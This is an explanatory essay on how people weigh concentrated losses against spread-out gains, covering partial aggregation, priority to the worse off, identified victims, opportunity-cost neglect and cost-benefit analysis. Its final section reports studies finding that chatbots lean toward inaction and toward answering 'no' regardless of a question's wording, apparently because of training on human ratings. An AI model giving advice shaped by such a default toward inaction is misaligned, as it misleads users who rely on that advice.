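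Many people seem to give extra weight to the few who lose most. Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 Americans how many patients with a lesser condition a hospital would have to treat before it should choose them over ten patients with a worse one. When the choice was between fatal appendicitis and a small cyst that hurts once a month, 94 percent said no number would be enough. Across six such comparisons, 39 percent of participants always said that no number would be enough, 58 percent said so in some, and 3 percent always named a number.

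Some of these refusals may not reflect a considered principle, since ticking "no matter how high the number" takes less effort than working out a figure. In one comparison, 56 percent said that no number of people with painful, unstable knees could outweigh ten people with constant headaches from a growth near the brain. Participants had rated the two conditions fairly close in severity, so even a believer in partial aggregation would normally accept that enough knee cases could outweigh the headaches.

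The theory also needs a way to decide which claims are large enough to count. Voorhoeve suggests asking which losses a person may refuse to bear to save a stranger's life. Someone may refuse to lose a leg, so lost legs count against a death, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a migraine, so migraines don't. Ordinary judgements don't follow this pattern closely. In another of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, about two-thirds of 138 participants said that no number of saved fingers could outweigh a life. About 41 percent of those who said this also thought they had no duty to give up even one finger to save somebody, which by Voorhoeve's test would make lost fingers count. This weakens the case that people apply such a rule, but it doesn't refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about what morality requires.

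Combining choices causes further trouble. The philosopher Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, examines an objection from Joe Horton, using hospital cases like these:

| Choice | Who should get the treatment |
|---|---|
| One person dying, or five people losing a limb | The five losing a limb |
| 100 people facing paraplegia, or 1,000 losing a finger | The 1,000 losing a finger |
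| Both of the groups that lost above, or both that won | The two groups that lost |

The last verdict reverses the others because lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against a death, so they stop counting once the dying person joins the comparison. Hart argues that every version of partial aggregation allows such reversals and that they are acceptable, just as a football team with weaker players can win if they play well together. Horton also makes a separate argument about cases with risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers it by rejecting the rules about series of choices that it depends on.

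If Hart is right, a voter could support two reforms separately and oppose them as a package without being inconsistent. A researcher who assumed that everyone adds up gains and losses would record this as an error.

### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view that adds everything up but gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. In Stefánsson's example, Ann's welfare is 50 and Bob's is 40, so a gain of 10 units does more moral good if Bob receives it. This differs from the declining value of money, because the 10 units already measure how much better each life becomes. The view is appealing because the person who is worse off seems to have the stronger claim to help.

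Giving modest extra weight to the worst off can reverse the result of the worked example. With a coefficient of 1, the gains of 1,249 exceed the losses of 940. Someone who gives the workers' losses a third more weight, because the workers end up with the lowest incomes, will count those losses as about 1,253 and reject the reform.

Priority depends on how badly off the losers are, not on how much they lose. If the 2,000 people losing $15,000 had started on $200,000 a year, their losses would come to only about 156, and giving priority to the worse off would reduce that figure further. To use this argument for the largest farms, a defender of the US sugar programme would have to show that their owners are worse off than the shoppers who pay for the programme.

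### Does it matter whether anyone knows who will lose?

Stefánsson describes a mine in which one miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. For the same money, the company could make the mine safer and reduce the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either choice saves about one life on average. Many people would rescue the trapped miner, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a bias.

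Norman Daniels argues that concentrated risk matters in itself. The trapped miner faces certain death, while each of the others will probably live whatever the company does, so the trapped miner has a stronger complaint if nobody helps. Stefánsson reaches a similar conclusion by proposing that an extra chance of survival does less moral good the higher a person's chances already are. For example, if moral value rose with the square root of the chance of survival, raising one miner's chance from 0 to 100 percent would add 1, while raising 100 miners' chances from 90 to 91 percent would add only about 0.53 in total. Stefánsson does not claim that people reason this way, and accepts that their actual preference for helping the few may often come from mistakes about statistics.

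Johann Frick's argument uses a form of contractualism that compares people's prospects before anyone acts. Żuradzki (2018) explains it in *The normative significance of identifiability* with the example of a million children who will all die without a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another protects 99.9 percent completely but does not save the rest. If every child has the same 0.1 percent risk, Frick's theory favours the second vaccine, because it gives each child the better prospect. If doctors already know which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail, those children have an overwhelming objection to it, and the theory favours the first. About 1,000 children would die if the second vaccine were used in either case.

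Critics reply that the unknown victims matter just as much. In a discussion of whether to spend money on preventing or treating AIDS, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Norcross imagines a governor who orders troops to record the names of the few survivors of a disaster in New York and then kill them. A second governor bombs the city before anyone can find out who survived. Norcross holds that the second killing is no less wrong, though no one will ever learn the victims' names. Caspar Hare adds that what matters to people is living, and that someone who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance of survival.

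Frick's theory also makes the right decision depend on what officials know. Żuradzki considers a version in which a gene determines which children the vaccine will fail. The theory favours the first vaccine if a test for the gene is cheap, and the second if the test is very expensive. The philosopher Francis objects that comparing prospects in this way gives identified victims implausibly high priority. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the theory also cannot explain why the victims of a risk that was acceptable beforehand should receive compensation afterwards.

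If concentrated risk matters, people can reasonably object more to a reform when a particular factory is certain to close than when 100,000 workers each have a 2 percent chance of losing their jobs. That would justify some of what looks like an identifiable victim effect in policy. It would not justify reacting more strongly because of a name or a photograph, since neither changes anyone's risk.

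It also would not justify Small and Loewenstein's finding that donors gave more when Habitat for Humanity had already chosen a family to house. All four families on its list needed a home equally, so the chosen family was no worse off than the others had been. Żuradzki shows that when everyone starts in the same danger, a concern for spreading chances fairly favours the people whose fate is still open, whereas these donors favoured the family already chosen. Żuradzki also notes that psychologists have not separated victims nobody has identified yet from those nobody could ever identify, although some philosophers think the distinction matters.

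### Sharing out pain in South Korea

In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), Zoh, Kim and colleagues tested whether people would accept more total harm to spare the person who would suffer most. In Seoul, 68 young adults decided how long other people would have to endure painfully cold water. The results on choices come from all 68, of whom 52 had brain scans.

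Each participant first spent 20 seconds in water at 4°C, then made 150 choices between one person and a group of three or four. The single person always faced at least as long in the water as each member of the group, but no longer than the group's combined time. A typical choice might be 120 seconds for one person or 60 seconds for each of three (180 in total). The researchers falsely said they might carry out one of the choices on real people. Participants mostly believed this, rating their belief at 4.0 out of 5.

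Participants spared the single person in 59 percent of choices, accepting an average of about 68 seconds more total harm. They disagreed widely about how much extra pain one person could acceptably bear. A general reluctance to act does not explain the result. In some choices one option would happen unless the participant pressed a button, and participants favoured this default only when it spared the single person.

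However, the researchers measured harm in seconds, which has the same problem as measuring losses in dollars. The second minute in icy water may hurt more than the first. If suffering grew with the square of time, one person's 120 seconds would count as 14,400 and three people's 60 seconds as 10,800, so a participant who wanted the least total suffering would spare the individual. Participants who did so may have accepted more total suffering to protect the worst-off person, or they may have correctly judged that the group would suffer less in total.

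The sample was also small, and the researchers had not fixed its size in advance. At most four people were on the other side of each choice, and each of them faced real pain, so the choices resemble death against paraplegia more than death against migraines. They provide little evidence of how people weigh one large loss against hundreds of tiny gains.

### When is the preference a bias?

People's rejection of the reform does not by itself establish a bias, because several defensible views also support rejecting it. These views give different answers about variants of the reform, as the table shows. The table assumes that status quo bias is strong enough to outweigh any of the gains, and that nobody has compensated the workers before the vote on repeal.

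| How a person decides | Adopt the reform | Adopt it with full compensation | Adopt it with ten times as many winners | Repeal it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds up utility (coefficient of 3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares losses person by person | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prefers whatever exists | No | No | No | No |

Researchers cannot tell the last three rows apart if they ask only about the original reform. Someone who wants to protect the workers should accept the reform once they are sure the workers will be compensated, and should usually want to repeal it if the workers never were. If the same person opposes all four changes, concern for the biggest losers does not explain their answers, though they may still distrust the promise of compensation or worry about disrupting people's plans.

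A study could show that people give the winners too little weight by holding participants to their own standard, provided they believed the figures. A researcher might ask how many people would have to gain $50 to justify one person's loss of $15,000, and later describe the reform, which has 500 winners for every loser, without mentioning that answer. A participant who said 400 and then rejects the reform, with no other objection, has given the winners less weight than they themselves think right. One who said that no number would be enough has been consistent, but the researcher could test how far they hold that view by asking whether they also want a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which would slow many drivers a little to save a few lives.

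## What helps people weigh such tradeoffs better?

A misleading advertisement could raise support for the reform in the worked example, so higher support alone doesn't show that a remedy has improved anyone's judgement. A better test adds a second reform that does more harm than good, such as giving a million people $30 each at a cost of $25,000 each to 2,000 workers. If the remedy raises support for the first reform and lowers it for the second, people are probably paying more attention to the totals. If it raises support for both, it is only persuading people to favour reform. Someone who would reject either reform to protect the workers may reasonably keep that view, so a good remedy need not change everyone's mind.

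Researchers seldom run this test. They more often check whether people's answers depend less on irrelevant wording or better match their stated priorities. Redesigning a tax or introducing it for a trial period can also raise support, but redesign changes the policy and a trial lets people experience it. Extra information alone can backfire, as it did with trade.

### Comparing options side by side

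People often judge an option with nothing to compare it to. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for a dictionary. One had 5,000 entries and was in mint condition, while the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, so those who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in mint condition. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

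The number of people who gain from a policy may be just as hard to judge without a comparison. Erlandsson tested this in ten online studies with 9,187 participants, using imaginary medical projects. Participants either rated one project from 0 to 100, rated two side by side, or chose between two. The table shows average ratings for five pairs in which the first project helps fewer people.

| First project or second project | Rated separately | Rated side by side | Chose the first |
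|---|---|---|---|
| 1 identified child or 3 unidentified children | 80 or 80 | 63 or 87 | 13% |
| 4 out of 4 patients or 6 out of 100 | 73 or 44 | 80 or 63 | 46% |
| 4 patients now or 6 in a year | 69 or 70 | 80 or 71 | 80% |
| 1 relative or 3 strangers | 70 or 63 | 71 or 76 | 70% |
| 4 Americans or 6 Poles | 68 or 72 | 71 or 75 | 47% |

Side-by-side comparison clearly helped in one study. Participants who saw only one project rated helping a single identified child as highly as helping three unidentified children, while those who saw both strongly preferred to help the three. Few people would defend valuing one child as much as three others merely because that child was identified.

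However, comparison did not always draw attention to the number of patients. In the third row, it led people to prefer helping four patients now over six in a year. That preference may be sensible if the later project could fall through, but it would disadvantage any policy whose benefits arrive slowly. Comparison can also bring out favouritism. When both projects helped six people, separate groups rated help for Americans and Poles about equally, but 85 percent of those who had to choose picked the Americans.

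Erlandsson attributes these results to how easily people can judge a feature on its own and how easily they can justify acting on it. Seeing two projects together makes all their differences easier to notice, including delay and nationality. People then act on the differences they feel they can justify using.

A government could use this method by presenting the reform next to a similar one with ten times as many winners. Putting a $50 gain next to a $15,000 loss would help less, because it draws attention to the amount per person rather than the totals. Erlandsson's largest comparison was between six patients and four, so it is still unknown whether people can compare a million winners with 2,000 losers this way.

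### Asking what else the money could do

People often overlook the opportunity cost of a choice, which is the best alternative it rules out. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a meta-analysis, describes a 2009 experiment in which some shoppers read that if they did not buy a $14.99 DVD, they could spend the money on something else. They already knew this, but the reminder cut the share willing to buy from 73 to 37 percent.

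Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, found a smaller effect among 957 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants acting as policymakers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when the opportunity cost was explicit.

A drop in support after a reminder of the cost could mean that people had been neglecting the cost, or that the reminder made them worry too much about it. *Slippery scales* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier pair of experiments that addressed this problem. Participants recommended prison sentences for a robber. Those who were told the cost to taxpayers chose shorter sentences than those who read nothing about it. A third group read that somebody else would pay, and chose sentences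 much like those of the group given no information. People seem to treat prison as free unless reminded of its cost, even though they care about the cost when they think of it.

In their 2020 study, Aharoni and colleagues also tested reminders of benefits. They asked 234 Americans to choose a sentence of up to six years for a 17-year-old who had sold methamphetamine. Some read that each year in custody would cost taxpayers $148,000, money that could otherwise fund services that reduce reoffending. This cost is spread out, at about 15 cents each if a million taxpayers share it. Some read that each year in custody would prevent three violent crimes.

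Participants who read about the cost recommended 1.96 years on average, compared with 2.75 for those who did not. The information about crime made no significant difference. But the figure of three crimes came from a pilot survey of what people already believed, so it was probably close to what participants expected, while the cost may have surprised them.

In a second experiment, 301 people recommended sentences of up to four years without being given any figures. Participants who first listed three negative consequences of custody recommended 1.74 years on average, compared with 2.18 for those who listed positive consequences and 2.16 for those who listed unrelated words. This suggests that a reminder can shorten recommended sentences without new facts, although both differences only just reached statistical significance. The experiment is weaker evidence about spread-out costs, because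 only a quarter of the negative consequences concerned money or what else it could be spent on. About half concerned harm to the offender or his family, so some participants may have shortened the sentence out of sympathy.

Reminding people of other uses for the money may work less well when a policy is unfamiliar. In a survey experiment in outlying Israeli towns, such reminders reduced support for investment in railways, but less so in towns without a railway. This may be because people without a railway overestimate how much one would change their lives. But they also have more to gain from one, so they might reasonably want it even after considering the alternatives.

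Lucas (2015), in *Out of Sight, out of Mind*, argues that voters demand too much government spending and regulation because they neglect opportunity costs. Lucas accepts that voters may also underestimate what government does for them, but expects the neglect of costs to offset this at least partly. If so, correcting only one of the two errors could make judgement worse. Suppose someone notices half the gains and half the losses in the worked example. They see $25 million against $15 million and support the reform. If they are then reminded of all the losses but none of the missing gains, they compare $25 million with $30 million and reject it.

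A fair reminder would therefore cover both sides, including the cost of doing nothing. Keeping a tariff also has an opportunity cost, since each shopper goes without $50 a year.

### Telling donors what works

Donors face a related problem, because some charities do far more good than others with the same money. *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) combined 416 results from 124 papers with 74,797 participants. In studies that measured people's views on effectiveness, those views correlated with giving at r = 0.42, which corresponds to about 18 percent of the variation in giving. In studies where experimenters varied effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.03, which corresponds to about 0.1 percent.

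The gap suggests that much of the first correlation is not causal. People who like a charity may both give to it and assume it works well. But the second figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.17. Saeri and colleagues estimated that attempts to increase donations have an average effect of r = 0.08, so information about effectiveness could still work as well as most other methods.

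Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may believe they give effectively when in practice they give out of empathy. But empathy may not cause much giving either. In the study about Christmas presents for poor children, making people more distressed did not increase their donations.

Donors do respond to some signs of efficiency. In a replication with 1,403 Americans, *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) found that people preferred charities that seemed to waste less (d = 0.70). Participants also preferred to split their money between charities, which reduces the total good if one charity achieves more per dollar than the rest. A figure such as "ten lives saved" may have little influence on donors who see no other charity's figure. Points of comparison helped in the French study of environmental policies.

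Warning people about their biases is riskier. In the original Rokia experiment, teaching donors about the bias made their giving more consistent, but mainly by reducing what they gave to Rokia.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments can also correct for biased attention through their own decision procedures, without changing how the public thinks. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials list a policy's effects, estimate their value in money and compare the total benefits with the total costs. Economists usually defend this as a way to avoid waste. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended it on psychological grounds, arguing that people judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, pick up alarm from one another, and concentrate on one risk while missing the side effects of reducing it. An analyst who has to list every important effect is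 less likely to overlook effects that get little public attention.

In the worked example, the analyst must multiply $50 by a million whether or not a reporter has interviewed a worker. The method would also have shown how little many Superfund clean-ups achieved for their cost. But Sunstein mainly offers evidence that people have these biases, not that officials make better decisions when they use the method. Officials who use it may also give too little weight to effects that are hard to price, such as the loss of a town's character.

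A more serious objection to cost-benefit analysis is that the total hides who bears the loss. *Priceless* (2004), by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, makes this objection. A net gain of $20 million looks the same whether 2,000 workers lose $15,000 each or a million people lose $30 each. An official who sees only the total cannot consider how much each worker loses, so a method meant to stop people neglecting spread-out benefits would lead them to neglect concentrated costs.

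Analysts can partly answer this by reporting how many people lose, how much each loses and how well off they are. They can also give more weight to poorer people's losses. US guidance from 2023 allowed such weights and suggested a coefficient of 1.4 for how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, though the Trump administration ordered the guidance withdrawn in 2025. If everyone starts on $40,000, that coefficient makes the reform's gains about 21 percent larger than its losses, compared with 67 percent in money alone.

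Weights do not satisfy someone who thinks small gains should never outweigh a large loss. That person needs to see the loss to each worker, while someone who adds up gains and losses needs the totals. A report that gives both helps each of them apply their own standard.

### Advice from AI

People also ask AI systems for moral advice, and a system that favoured inaction could strengthen opposition to reform. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to 13 moral dilemmas, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when a reworded question reversed the meaning of "no", a bias that people did not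 share.

The biases may come from the extra training that companies use to turn a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of one model, Llama 3.1, showed both biases, but the version without that training did not. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who see one answer at a time may not notice that the model would give a contradictory answer if the question were reversed.

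*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 dilemmas, each with two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will end the deer's suffering only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that advises the driver to do nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so its advice cannot be based on the outcome.

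Models gave this pair of answers in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas, including 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 percent for Grok 4.3. Larger models gave it less often than smaller ones from the same family; for Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 to 11 percent. The researchers had selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, and on a random selection the rates for Claude and Grok were 8 and 5 percent.

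These results don't show whether newer models still have a stronger omission bias than people, because no people took the test. Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" regardless of the question would appear to have omission bias. By the time the study came out in October 2026, the leading companies had also released more capable models than those it tested.

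Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions on eight of the models. The table shows the average percentage of dilemmas in which a model did nothing in both versions, intervened in both, or consistently preferred one result.

| Instruction | Did nothing twice | Intervened twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle first | 21 | 11 | 68 |
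| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40 | 5 | 54 |
| Answer, then imagine the reverse situation | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Thinking before answering made the models more consistent, although some of the reduction in omission bias came from the models intervening too often. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the first row may overstate the bias users encounter. The last instruction resembles the reversal test but made the models much less consistent, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

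Even consistent advice can depend on which AI model a person asks. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test in which recent Claude models were the most likely to follow moral rules regardless of the consequences, while Grok 4.2 gave consequences the most weight. Two such models could give opposite advice on a reform that harms a few people to help many, without a logical error in either answer.

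*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's advice seemed to influence users' moral judgements without their knowing. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether biased advice changes what people think. A user can guard against some of this influence by asking whether a government should adopt a reform and then, in a new conversation, whether it should cancel the same reform the day before it takes effect. If the model answers "no" to both, its advice depends on which option is the default, rather than on who gains and loses.
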